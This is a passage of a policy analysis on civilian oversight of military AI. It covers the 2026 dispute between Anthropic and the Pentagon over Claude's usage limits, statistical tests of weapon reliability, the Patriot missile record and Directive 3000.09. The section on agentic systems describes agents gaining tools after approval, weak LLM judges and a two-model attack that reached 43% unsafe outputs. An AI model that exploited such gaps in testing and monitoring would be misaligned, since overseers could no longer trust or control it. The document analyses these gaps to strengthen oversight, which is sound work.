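| Centralised capacity-building | Builds its own expertise so that it can do without firms | Moderate | Strong | Mid to late 2010s |
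| Hard regulation | Relies on firms but sets binding rules, monitors them and punishes breaches | Strong | Strong | Early 2020s |

In the 1990s, according to a case study of American autonomous weapons, the United States spent about thirteen times as much on defence as China, and the Pentagon's research agency developed AI with universities and companies. As the technology advanced rapidly in the 2000s, officials let industry set most of its own rules. The army treated Boeing almost as a partner in Future Combat Systems, a plan for networked crewed and uncrewed vehicles. It then had trouble overseeing the company's work, and the programme was cancelled.

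By 2015 American defence spending was only 3.7 times China's. The Department of Defense tried to build its own expertise and in 2018 founded the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) later replaced. But staff lacked the necessary skills, and companies were better at attracting talent. In the early 2020s officials turned back to companies, this time with stricter rules, such as a vetted list of drones and a ban on exporting AI chips to China.

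In each period, dissatisfaction with one mode helped bring about the next. Johansen and Kruck concluded that party politics explains these changes poorly. Soft regulation continued from George W. Bush's presidency into Barack Obama's, and the attempt to build expertise inside the state peaked in Donald Trump's first term, although Republicans usually prefer markets.

The case study has only one period for each combination of conditions, so misjudging a single period would seriously weaken the theory. The late 2010s are the most likely to have been misjudged. Johansen and Kruck rate technological change in those years as moderate, partly because the number of AI patents levelled off, but the Go match that so surprised Lee Sedol took place in 2016. Their more general claim, that no arrangement satisfies a government for long, looks safer.

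Rivalry and technological change were both intense in 2026, so the theory would predict hard regulation. The department did use binding terms and severe sanctions that year, but it used them to remove a company's restrictions on military AI.

### The Anthropic dispute

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms for military work allowed many uses, including offensive cyber operations, but always forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. At first the defence department did not treat these two limits as a security problem. It granted Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance, and in July 2025 its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

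That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a departmental platform. The department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two limits. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. According to GAO, his strategy also described Responsible AI as the use of models without company policies that might limit lawful military applications.

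Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the limits to Michael in a series of emails. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He wrote that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible" in surveillance in ways that existing law does not address, and the company feared that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He said that the proposals came from Anthropic's understanding of how its models fail, and that he was not questioning the department's expertise in running operations. He also offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

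Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would treat it as a danger to national security by declaring it a supply-chain risk, or might treat it as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits.

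Amodei refused in public on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon. In an internal message, which The Information later published, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in that agreement as "safety theater". He was describing a competitor's deal on the day he lost his own, so his message is weak evidence of what the agreement contains.

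Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March, relying on two laws. In a memorandum dated 2 March, Michael justified it by writing that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, that it had asked for a role in approving operational decisions, and that its leaders had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites media reports that this operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. On 4 March, after the designation was signed, Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

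Anthropic sued in two courts because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California suspended the government's measures in March and ruled most of them unlawful on 27 August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, and that the first law concerns sabotage by an adversary, which is very different from an open disagreement over contract terms. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to Claude after deployment, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

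On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the department under the second law, by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny quotes the majority as saying that the law's definition of risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the majority thought the department could not rely on models that are never updated. The majority also disagreed with Lin about the motive, finding that the department excluded Anthropic for refusing the contract term and not for its public advocacy. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law covers deliberate and deceptive subversion, not a contractor's honest enforcement of restrictions that the government dislikes.

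The exclusion therefore stands for now. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described how quickly the department was replacing Claude. Yet other parts of the government had been discussing how to use Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, and according to news reports in April, the National Security Agency had begun deploying it. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

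### Who should set limits on the use of force?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power" over military operations. His argument is the usual case for civilian control, applied to a company instead of a general. Voters can replace a president who authorises something terrible, but they have no such power over Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. A company that forbids a lawful use because it thinks the use unwise claims a power that Feaver would deny even to generals. Limits written by companies would also vary between suppliers, so soldiers might need to know which company's model they were using to know what it could do.

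The government's more practical worry is depending on a supplier in the middle of a battle. Michael testified that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the limits. A commander who must telephone a supplier for permission has given up part of a military decision, even if Anthropic meant this as flexibility. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when the supplier of a critical system keeps control over lawful military uses. He accepts, though, that a company may criticise the government and decline its business.

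The argument for the developer starts from that freedom to decline. A firm that won't sell a product for some purpose does not stop the government from pursuing that purpose as long as other firms will. The government had an agreement with OpenAI within hours, and Hegseth himself said there were many such firms. If only one company could build such models, "veto" would be a fairer word, and the argument for letting the company decide would be much weaker.

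Developers also know things about their products that customers do not. If a company's tests suggest that its model will mistake civilians for soldiers, it seems reasonable for the company to refuse to supply it for autonomous attacks, even if the law permits it.

The law permits a great deal in military AI because legislators have not yet dealt with much of it. Even Directive 3000.09 is department policy, not law. A supplier that accepts "any lawful use" agrees in advance to any use that Congress has not forbidden and future officials decide to allow. Amodei made a similar point about surveillance. Still, these gaps are a reason for Congress to legislate. They do not give a company the authority to set rules for everyone, and its own limits are at best a stopgap until Congress acts.

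Anthropic combined two kinds of objection that a minister should separate. The claim that Claude is too unreliable for autonomous warfare is factual, and a minister should treat it as expert evidence. Tests could refute it, and a better model might make it out of date. But the company also told the court that giving up the limits would "contradict our deeply held values", and no test can settle that. Those values may be a good reason for Anthropic not to sell, but they give it no special authority over what the government does with somebody else's model.

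These two positions are easier to reconcile than the quarrel suggests, because elected governments can set the limits on force while companies decide what they will sell. It is harder to say whether a government may do more to a reluctant supplier than buy from another company. CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the appeals ruling turns a defence against foreign spying into a way to coerce suppliers. Henderson similarly worried that whichever company replaces Anthropic could also have to choose between accepting the secretary's terms and being labelled a security threat.

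### When the supplier and the department disagree

For a legislator, a quarrel like this one works as a fire alarm in Feaver's sense. The lawsuits made both sides put their claims on record. Otherwise the public would probably not know who tests Claude before the military uses it, or that Anthropic cannot see what happens afterwards. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) also relied on records that The Intercept had to sue to obtain.

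A supplier's warning about its own product deserves more weight than its praise. Companies seldom profit by telling a large customer that a product is unfit for something the customer wants, and Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. This is not conclusive, because a reputation for caution may attract other customers, and Michael accused Anthropic of exploiting the negotiations for publicity. A company that objects to a use on moral grounds may also be too quick to conclude that its model is unreliable for that use.

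At the February meeting, Hegseth responded to a claim about Claude's reliability with a claim about the department's authority. Both claims could be correct, since the department may be entitled to put Claude in an autonomous weapon even if Claude is bad at the job. A legislator also could not assume that Hegseth spoke for the department's engineers or for the officers who would use the weapon, because political appointees made the government's case.

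A civilian judging between the company and the department should ask each for information only it can provide. The company can show which tests its model failed and say what result would make it withdraw its objection. The department can show how the model performed on the department's own prompts and say whether any unit plans to use it for the disputed purpose. If no unit does, the disagreement is about principle and there is time to legislate, but if one does, the civilian needs an independent test before deciding.

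Other suppliers' silence is much less informative than Hegseth suggested. They may be silent because their models are more reliable, because they worry less, or because they are afraid to speak. Fear became a more plausible explanation after February. A group of 38 employees of major AI companies told Lin's court that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about the technology's risks.

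Replacing the supplier doesn't remove the technical problem either. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Neomi Rao, one of the majority, calling Claude "a fundamental black box". That description is fair, and it applies equally to the models that replaced Claude.

The first law required Hegseth to tell the relevant congressional committees which milder measures he had considered and why they would not work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the six identical letters he sent did not discuss this. The letters therefore gave legislators the department's conclusion but not the reasoning they needed to compare it with Anthropic's.

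## How can a civilian judge a claim that an AI system is reliable?

If an army tells a minister that its target recogniser is 95% accurate, she cannot check that figure herself. Even without knowing how the model works, though, she can ask what the figure is a percentage of, how many trials support it and how closely those trials resemble the war she expects.

### What "95% accurate" leaves out

A percentage means little unless the developers say which task they tested. They could have measured whether the recogniser notices a vehicle in a wide landscape, whether it tells a tank from a tractor in a picture cropped around the vehicle, or whether it tells an enemy tank from a friendly one. A score on cropped pictures leaves out every vehicle that the software would have overlooked. What the developers counted also matters. If the camera takes 30 pictures a second, errors in 5% of pictures could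 mean a momentary false alarm more than once a second, or one tractor mistaken for a tank for one continuous minute in every twenty.

An image-recognition model can look better than it is if developers test it on pictures from the same films they used for training, because it may have partly memorised the scenes. A fair test uses pictures that the developers have never seen and preferably did not choose.

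Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, warn that a system trained on images of many landscapes but validated only in temperate Europe may do worse in the tropics. This can happen when developers keep adjusting a model to the place where they test it and fit it too closely to that place. The paper also describes a forest-trained model that misidentifies vehicles in the desert, but only as an illustration, and it doesn't measure the loss of accuracy. A minister should therefore ask for test scores from the terrain where she plans to use the system, since no general rule can predict them.

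An average score can also hide poor performance in bad weather. Suppose 90% of the test pictures are clear and the recogniser gets 99% of those right, but the other 10% are foggy and it gets only 59% of those right. The overall score is 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 59%, or 95%. An enemy who learns of this weakness will move his tanks in fog, and the recogniser's accuracy will fall to 59%. Netting and decoys cause the same problem, because the enemy decides how often to use them.

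### Why most alerts can be wrong

Even under the tested conditions, the minister needs two numbers instead of one. Sensitivity is the share of real targets that the recogniser detects. Specificity is the share of other objects that it correctly classifies as non-targets. Suppose both are 95% and the drone flies over farmland where 1 object in 100 is a real target.

Out of 10,000 objects, 100 are targets, and the recogniser raises an alert for 95 of them. The other 9,900 are tractors, lorries, sheds and the like. It wrongly raises an alert for 5% of those, which is 495. The operator therefore sees 590 alerts, of which 95 are correct:

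95 ÷ (95 + 495) ≈ 16%.

The recogniser is 95% accurate here, but about five in six of its alerts are wrong. Software that never raised an alert would be 99% accurate over the same farmland. The share of alerts that are correct depends heavily on how common targets are, which statisticians call the base rate. If half the objects were tanks, as they might be on a test range, 95% of alerts would be correct, but if only 1 object in 1,000 were a tank, about 2% would be.

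The mix of errors matters as well. On a test set with equal numbers of tanks and other vehicles, a recogniser that misses a tenth of the tanks and makes no other mistakes scores 95%. So does one that finds every tank but also labels a tenth of the other vehicles as tanks. Over the farmland, every alert from the first would be correct, but only about 9% of alerts from the second would be.

Whether it is acceptable for only 16% of alerts to be correct depends on what happens after an alert. The recogniser could be very useful to an analyst searching drone footage, because it narrows 10,000 objects to 590 and keeps 95 of the 100 tanks. A weapon that fired at every alert would attack 495 things that were not tanks. To make 95% of alerts correct over this farmland without losing sensitivity, the developers would need to raise specificity from 95% to about 99.95%, cutting false alarms from 495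 to about 5.

Engineers may reply that the drone will fire only after two alerts on the same object. If errors in the two alerts were unrelated, this would raise the share of correct alerts to about 78%. But a tractor that resembles a tank in one picture will probably resemble one in the next, so the real improvement could be much smaller.

### How many trials are enough?

Testers can calculate how much a run of successes proves. If a system fails in a proportion p of trials, and the trials are independent, the chance that it gets through n of them without failing is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The testers want a run so long that a system with that failure rate would be unlikely to survive it. If C is the confidence they want, the number of failure-free trials is

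n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(1 − p),

where ln is the natural logarithm, and testers round the answer up. At 95% confidence, ruling out a failure rate of 5% takes 59 failure-free trials. Ruling out 1% takes 299, and ruling out 0.1% takes about 2,995. A handy approximation at this level of confidence is 3 divided by the failure rate.

Here, "95% confidence" means that a system with a failure rate of 1% or more would pass such a test at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that the system is 95% reliable, or that there is a 95% chance that its failure rate is below 1%.

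Testers who plan to allow for one failure need 473 trials with no more than one failure to support the same claim about 1%. If they instead discard a failed run and start again until they get 299 trials without a failure, the result no longer supports the claim. The minister should therefore ask for the results of every trial, including those the army excluded as invalid, and the reason for each exclusion.

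Expensive weapons rarely get hundreds of live trials. Ten successes in a row at a demonstration rule out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates of about 26% or more. Simulations can supply more trials, but their results are good evidence only if someone has checked the simulations against reality.

The formula also rests on the assumptions that the trials are independent, that the test conditions are representative of service, and that the system tested is the one soldiers will use. Armed forces can easily break all three assumptions without anyone lying.

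Test results aren't independent when testers count the same event many times. Suppose the army reports that the system got 300 pictures right, 30 from each of ten flights. If all the pictures from a flight show the same vehicles in the same light, the system may get them all right or all wrong. If it always does, the army has in effect run only ten trials, and the upper limit on the error rate is again 26%.

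Test conditions can differ from real use in ways that nobody thinks to list. In the 1991 Gulf War, a battery of Patriots, American air-defence missiles, failed to track and intercept an Iraqi Scud missile at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. According to GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a software fault made the battery's tracking less accurate the longer it ran, and it had been running for over 100 hours. GAO's *Patriot Missile Software Problem* explains that engineers had originally designed the system to operate for only a few hours in one place. A thousand successful one-hour tests could have missed the fault.

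This method assumes that the system stays the same, but software updates change it. If the army retrains the recogniser every week, it would need 299 new trials every week to support the same claim. Retesting the recogniser on stored pictures is cheap and catches many faults, but developers who keep reusing the same pictures may end up tuning the model to them. Testing it on live flights avoids this problem but costs far more.

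An adaptive enemy is harder to allow for, because the formula applies only when conditions arise by chance. An enemy looks for whatever defeats the recogniser and then repeats it. A failure rate of 1% in ordinary traffic may become 80% once the enemy finds the right camouflage netting. Running more ordinary trials is no substitute for having a hostile team try to fool the system, so independent testers can give such a team time and money and report what worked.

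### The assurance case

Test conditions never match service conditions exactly, so somebody has to explain why the results should carry over. One way to do this is with an assurance case, a structured argument that links claims about a system to the evidence for them (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026, *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*).

A usable claim about the recogniser might be that it mistakes fewer than 1 in 1,000 civilian vehicles for tanks by day, in clear weather, over the farmland of one named region. The evidence might be 3,000 separate encounters with civilian vehicles, none of them mislabelled. The argument would give reasons to believe that the test farms resemble the region's farms, that the encounters count as separate, and that the drone runs the version the testers used. A claim that the recogniser is "95% accurate" is too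 vague to support such a case.

A civilian can often judge the argument better than the evidence. She may be unable to rerun the test, but she can see that nobody has explained why results from May should hold in November. Richard and colleagues worry most about an assurance case whose evidence isn't soundly connected to its claims, because such a case looks complete. They also separate testing and evaluation from the decision to field a system, which someone outside the test organisation usually makes by weighing the results against need, cost and time.

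### The dispute over the Patriot

After the Gulf War, politicians had trouble judging the US Army's claims about the Patriot missile system because they depended on the army and Raytheon, the manufacturer, to tell them how many Scuds it had stopped. The Patriot was not an AI system in today's sense, but its computer tracked targets and guided interceptors towards them.

Official figures for the Patriot missile's success against Scuds in the Gulf War fell repeatedly. General Norman Schwarzkopf once put the record at 33 out of 33 and President George H. W. Bush put it at 41 out of 42, according to TIME's *Was Gulf War Hardware Oversold*. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999), by members of an American Physical Society panel, gives the army's estimates of the overall success rate as 96% in March 1991, 69% in May 1991 and 59%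 in April 1992. The last estimate covers the roughly 44 Scuds at which Patriots fired, and counts as successes a few that the army thought a Patriot had diverted or weakened without destroying the warhead.

GAO's first check required no knowledge of missiles. Its auditors looked for the records behind a claim of about 70%. Davis (1992) told a House subcommittee in *Operation Desert Storm* that one of the army's two main sources was a spreadsheet an officer had compiled from telephone calls to keep himself and his colleagues informed. The officer told GAO that he had never meant it as an analysis. In several entries, operators reported destroying more warheads than the number of missiles Iraq had launched.

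The other source was a draft laboratory report on damage to the ground, which covered only about a third of the engagements in Saudi Arabia. It relied on one engineer, who reached the sites days or weeks after the impacts, often after soldiers or residents had filled the craters. The report assumed that a Patriot had destroyed a warhead unless someone found damage from it, although some units had not looked. *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness* (Hildreth, 1992), a study by Congress's research service, noted that in about a fifth of the kills the army claimed, the warhead could have landed in open or thinly populated country, where it might have exploded unseen. The study suggested adding categories such as "probable kill" and "unknown", which would have kept missing evidence from counting as success.

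The Patriot's own computer records were also doubtful evidence. The House Committee on Government Operations reported in *Performance of the Patriot Missile System* that the computer could record a probable kill when the interceptor exploded at up to six times the distance needed to destroy a warhead. The army paid Raytheon $520,000 to help analyse the results. The committee also found that at least 45% of the 158 Patriots fired had gone after debris or false targets, because the Scuds broke up as they fell.

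By April 1992 the army claimed high confidence that it had destroyed only 25% of the warheads it had targeted. That September, GAO published *Operation Desert Storm* (1992), a fuller report with the same main title as Davis's testimony. GAO found strong evidence that a warhead was destroyed in about 9% of engagements, such as a recovered Scud with Patriot fragments in it. The evidence for the other 16% was weaker, such as radar data showing that a Patriot had come close. Patriots may also have destroyed warheads without leaving good evidence, so the 9% is not a success rate. GAO concluded that the army had not collected the data needed to know the actual rate.

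Theodore Postol and George Lewis of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tried to fill that gap with television footage. News cameras recorded about 30 frames a second. A Scud at high altitude could travel about 70 metres between frames, while a Patriot had to explode within roughly 5 to 10 metres of it to be lethal. The footage therefore could not confirm a hit, but Postol and Lewis argued that it could confirm a large miss. They counted a clear miss only if the distance between the Scud and the explosion was at least three times the distance the Scud moved between frames. Using these results along with flashes and damage on the ground, they found no destroyed warheads in 27 to 29 engagements.

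The army's 59% success rate implied 18 failures in all 44 engagements, but Postol and Lewis counted at least 26 failures among those they could score. As Sullivan and colleagues pointed out, no statistical analysis is needed to see the contradiction. Israeli assessments were also much lower than the American ones. Moshe Arens, Israel's defence minister during the war, later said that Patriots had intercepted at most one Scud over Israel.

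In *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992), GAO also checked the critic's evidence. Experts from universities, industry and government said the footage was too slow, lacked depth and might combine different engagements, so nobody could use it to count hits or misses. GAO did not do its own technical review of the videos. Sullivan and colleagues later examined the objections in detail and rejected most of them, mainly because a very large miss remains visible on poor film. One of the six authors still doubted that Postol and Lewis had correctly identified the warheads.

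The most detailed reply was *Response to Science & Global Security Article "Technical Debate over Patriot Performance"* (Stein, Kantelis and Zimmerman, 1999), written by two Raytheon employees and a physicist who had defended the Patriot before Congress. They argued that the critics' criteria made success almost impossible, because an interceptor could disable a warhead with a few fragments and leave it on course, and the impact alone could then cause a flash. By their count, extensive ground damage established failure in only 8 of the 29 engagements. Another 4 were judged failures because of apparent clear misses, but the army disputed 2 of these, and in both cases searchers had recovered debris that pointed to a hit. Judgments about the other 17 depended mostly on how one interpreted moving lights and flashes.

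By this reply's count, both sides accepted 10 failures out of 29. The debris is a good reason to doubt the critics' score of zero. Access to the army's records would have helped most with the 17 remaining cases. In 1994 the American Physical Society offered to compare the videos with the classified data, but the Defense Department declined, saying another review would add little. Sullivan and colleagues concluded that a weapon's programme office and its manufacturer should not be the only ones to study its performance after a war. Stein and colleagues said they agreed almost completely with the panel's general lessons.

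Better records during the war would have settled more about Patriot's performance than better analysis afterwards. Most Patriot units operated without data recorders, apparently because the army feared that recorders might cause malfunctions. Sullivan and colleagues proposed sending technical staff with complex weapons to collect data, and treating combat as a continuation of testing.

### When the system is an agent

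That proposal matters even more for agentic AI, whose behaviour can change while it is in service. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, in which AI agents are meant to search intelligence and operational systems continuously and offer commanders options. The Pentagon promised rigorous testing. In August, Richard and colleagues asked how much confidence existing methods could justify in such systems when used for command and control, the work of directing forces.

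They reviewed 26 documents, mainly American, British and NATO ones, and extracted 240 testing practices. They then worked out what each practice assumes about the system under test, which gave eight assumptions in total, and they argue that agents weaken all of them.

| Assumption | What testers rely on | How an agent weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded behaviour | They can sort behaviour into classes and sample each class | It invents new sequences of actions |
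| Known inputs | They know in advance what information the system will receive | It chooses which sources to consult |
| Fixed connections | Its tools and data links stay as tested | It can gain tools and helper agents after approval |
| Repeatable behaviour | Repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process | A small early difference can grow with each step |
| Current evidence | Results hold until somebody declares a change | Its memory changes how it acts, with no new software version |
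| Stable objective | The goal stays fixed during the task | It reorders priorities as events unfold |
| Predictable combination | Tests of the parts are a guide to the whole | Sound answers from several agents can conflict when combined |
| Effective supervision | A person understands it and has time to intervene | Its speed and changing behaviour make both harder |

The formula for failure-free trials also requires repeatable behaviour and current evidence. An accurate record of 299 runs of an agent may therefore be weak evidence of how it will behave a month later. Richard and colleagues find that the damage is to the argument connecting evidence to claims, so a test report can meet every formal requirement and still be a poor guide to how the system will perform in service.

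In one invented scenario, an agent proposes moving a maintenance unit from one support area to another, and moving the unit that protects the main attack an hour before the attack starts. Conventional testing might class both as "reassign a unit" and pass the whole class after one example. In another scenario, an agent keeps a picture of nearby ships and hands it to each new watch officer. The picture mixes what sensors observed with what the agent inferred, and the officer cannot tell which is which. Because the software version is the same, nothing prompts a new test. This would also make it hard to apply Directive 3000.09's rule that a weapon needs fresh review when it substantially differs from the approved one.

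Broad claims that an agent is reliable are therefore unsupported by the documented methods. Richard and colleagues think four narrower kinds of claim remain supportable, if the methods for testing them mature:

- **A bounded mission.** The army names the role and circumstances in which it trusts the agent. Makers of self-driving cars do something similar with roads, weather and speeds, though an enemy makes military circumstances harder to list.
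- **Correct steps.** Testers check the whole path to an answer, including the tools that the agent chose, because a sensible recommendation can follow from an unsafe or invalid plan.
- **Enforced limits.** Separate software checks dangerous actions against written rules and blocks violations before they happen. This suits rules such as "never contact this system" better than a commander's general intent.
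- **Known variation.** Testers run the same task repeatedly from the same starting point and report how much the results differ, so that later changes stand out.

The methods for checking these claims also need to be tested. Some developers use another language model to judge an agent's steps, but in the first benchmark with expert labels, no such judge did well on every type of task. Combining components can also create new risks. In one experiment that Richard and colleagues cite, an attacker obtained unsafe outputs 43% of the time by using two models together, although attacking either model alone worked less than 3% of the time. Neither experiment involved a military command system.

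The study recommends collecting part of the evidence while the system is in use. An army could keep a frozen copy of the approved agent and periodically give it and the working version the same inputs, to see how far the working version's behaviour has changed. The evidence would expire under stated conditions, and a named official would be responsible for the remaining uncertainty. A minister would therefore have to keep renewing her approval instead of giving it once.

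Richard and colleagues based the study's conclusions on documents and a dozen interviews, and ran no tests of their own. Classified programmes may have solved problems that appear unsolved in public sources. The study excludes older and simpler machine learning, so it gives no reason to reject the target recogniser. But if the army connects that recogniser to an agent that decides where to look next, the recogniser's good test results will not apply to the combined system.

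### Questions to ask before approval

A minister or legislator needs no specialist training to ask the army the following questions. She may want a statistician to help her with some of the answers, but an answer in the right-hand column is reason enough to delay.

| Question | Answer that should delay approval |
|---|---|
| What share of targets does it miss, and what share of other objects does it call targets? | The army has only one overall percentage |
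| How common are targets where we will use it, and how many alerts will be correct there? | Nobody has worked it out, or most alerts will be wrong and the weapon fires without a further check |
| What is its score in the worst terrain and weather we expect? | The army has only an average, or has not tested there |
| Who tried to deceive it, and what worked? | Nobody tried, or only its developers did |
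| How many independent trials were there, how many failed, and what failure rate do they rule out? | The trials cannot rule out the rate that civilians have said is unacceptable, or the army left out failures without good reason |
| Who chose the test data and scored the results? | Only the programme office and the company did, with no check by the Pentagon test office or another independent body |
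| What has changed since the test? | The software is new and untested, or nobody has decided which changes require a new test |
| How will we learn about failures in service? | Nobody will record them, or the army will count unknown outcomes as successes |
| If it is an agent, which tools and sources may it use, and what stops it using others? | The list can grow without approval, or written instructions are the only barrier |
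| What result would make you withdraw the claim? | The army cannot name one |

While delaying full approval, the minister could allow the recogniser on unarmed scout drones in clear weather, where a false alarm would take up only a few seconds of an analyst's time. Testers could meanwhile collect results in fog. In an emergency, she may have to accept much less evidence. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the US Army had three Patriot missiles of the type it needed against Scuds. It changed the software in under a week to cope with a faster Scud than the designers had planned for, and could not have run 299 live trials first. A minister in that position can still approve the weapon, but the army should tell her that its reliability is unknown, and she should require the army to record what happens.

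## How can a civilian judge a claim that a human remains in control?

Accuracy tests measure how well the recogniser performs, but the army also claims that its armed drone stays under human control. To judge that claim, the minister needs to know what the operator decides, with what information and in how much time. The usual assurance, that a human is "in the loop", includes none of this. A Pentagon official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* said that under Directive 3000.09 "a human operator has always been in the loop". The phrase does not appear in the directive, which sets out how a service can get approval for a weapon that picks its own targets.

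### Four arrangements behind one phrase

Specialists usually say that a human is "in the loop" if the machine waits for approval, and "on the loop" if it acts unless someone stops it. Officials can use these terms more loosely, so that even a person who only launches a drone seems to qualify. The army's drone could work in any of the ways below (the times are invented).

| Arrangement | What the operator sees | Time to decide | How to refuse | What a log could show |
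|---|---|---|---|---|
| The operator selects a vehicle and the drone follows and hits it | Live video | As long as the vehicle is in view | Do nothing | Which vehicle the operator chose, and when |
| The drone proposes a vehicle and waits for approval | A cropped picture labelled "tank" | 20 seconds | Do nothing, or press "reject" | Each alert, the answer and the delay |
| The drone announces a target and attacks unless stopped | The same picture, with a countdown | 5 seconds | Press "stop" in time, over a working radio link | Each veto, though silence could mean agreement or inattention |
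| The operator sends the drone into an area, where it chooses targets | Maps and intelligence reports before launch | Hours before launch, none afterwards | Don't launch | The launch order, and whatever the drone transmits |

A drone that attacks only if a human approves can look much the same on a screen as one that attacks unless a human vetoes it. When the enemy jams the radio link, the first holds its fire and the second attacks.

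A person can make more decisions while exercising less judgment. A commander who spends an hour confirming that a valley holds no civilians, then sends a drone to find and attack targets there, may have thought harder about the attack than an operator who approves forty alerts in a row.

Operators also cannot correct an error that the screen does not show. Early in the 2026 war with Iran, according to NOTUS, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school labelled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. A person who approved the target because of that label had no real chance to prevent the mistake, whether or not AI helped to pick it. In the war's first 24 hours, Claude reportedly helped to organise 1,000 attacks, or one every 86 seconds. Staff working in parallel could have spent far longer on each, so the minister would need to know how many people were deciding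 as well as how many attacks they approved.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Paul Scharre, now at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, led the group that drafted the directive in 2012. Its first major update came in January 2023, as he noted in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023).

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) bases its main distinction on who selects the target. The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select either individual targets or a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but a particular model of tank does not count as a group. An operator who marks one column of vehicles on the screen has therefore selected a target, while one who tells the drone to attack any tank of a certain model in the valley has left the selection to the drone. Even a semi-autonomous weapon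 may do a great deal by itself, including finding possible targets, pointing them out to the operator and timing the shot.

The two senior reviews that autonomous weapons normally need check different aspects of human control.

| Stage | Civilian reviewers | Military reviewer | What they verify about human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before formal development | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering | Vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs | The design would allow appropriate human judgment, and the weapon stops or asks for instructions if it cannot finish an attack within the intended time and area |
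| Before fielding | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment | Vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Demonstrations have shown that people can exercise that judgment, and trained operators can understand the controls, see the system's status and switch functions off |

Formal development starts only after engineers have completed a preliminary design, so the army may already have decided how much the operator sees before any of these officials reviews the system. The second review is more useful to the minister because it calls for a demonstration. The working group that advises the reviewers includes people from the Pentagon test office, the general counsel's office, the CDAO and the Joint Staff. All its members must be government employees or serving personnel, so outside experts cannot join.

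Four kinds of weapon skip the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are intended to act autonomously
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or mass attacks
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations
- autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment, for example by jamming it.

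The defensive weapons on this list may select equipment as targets but not people. The argument for exempting them is strong, since a crew under missile attack may have only seconds to respond. That argument doesn't apply to a drone that hunts vehicles, and the army's drone is exempt from senior review only if an operator selects each target. Officials are supposed to document their decision on whether the drone needs review before development and again before fielding. The minister should ask for the document and check whether it describes everything the drone can do or only how the army intends to use it.

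The deputy secretary can waive the senior review for "urgent military need", but the directive's requirements for human judgment, realistic testing and a legal review still apply. The waiver removes the check by officials outside the service that those requirements have been met. The directive does not define urgent need or set a time limit on waivers. Congress addressed these waivers in the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *AI Governance in the FY26 NDAA*.

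### What it leaves undefined

The most important undefined phrase is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It dates from 2012, and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for not clarifying it in the update. Arms Control Today also found no clear definition, though a Senate bill for fiscal 2027 proposes one.

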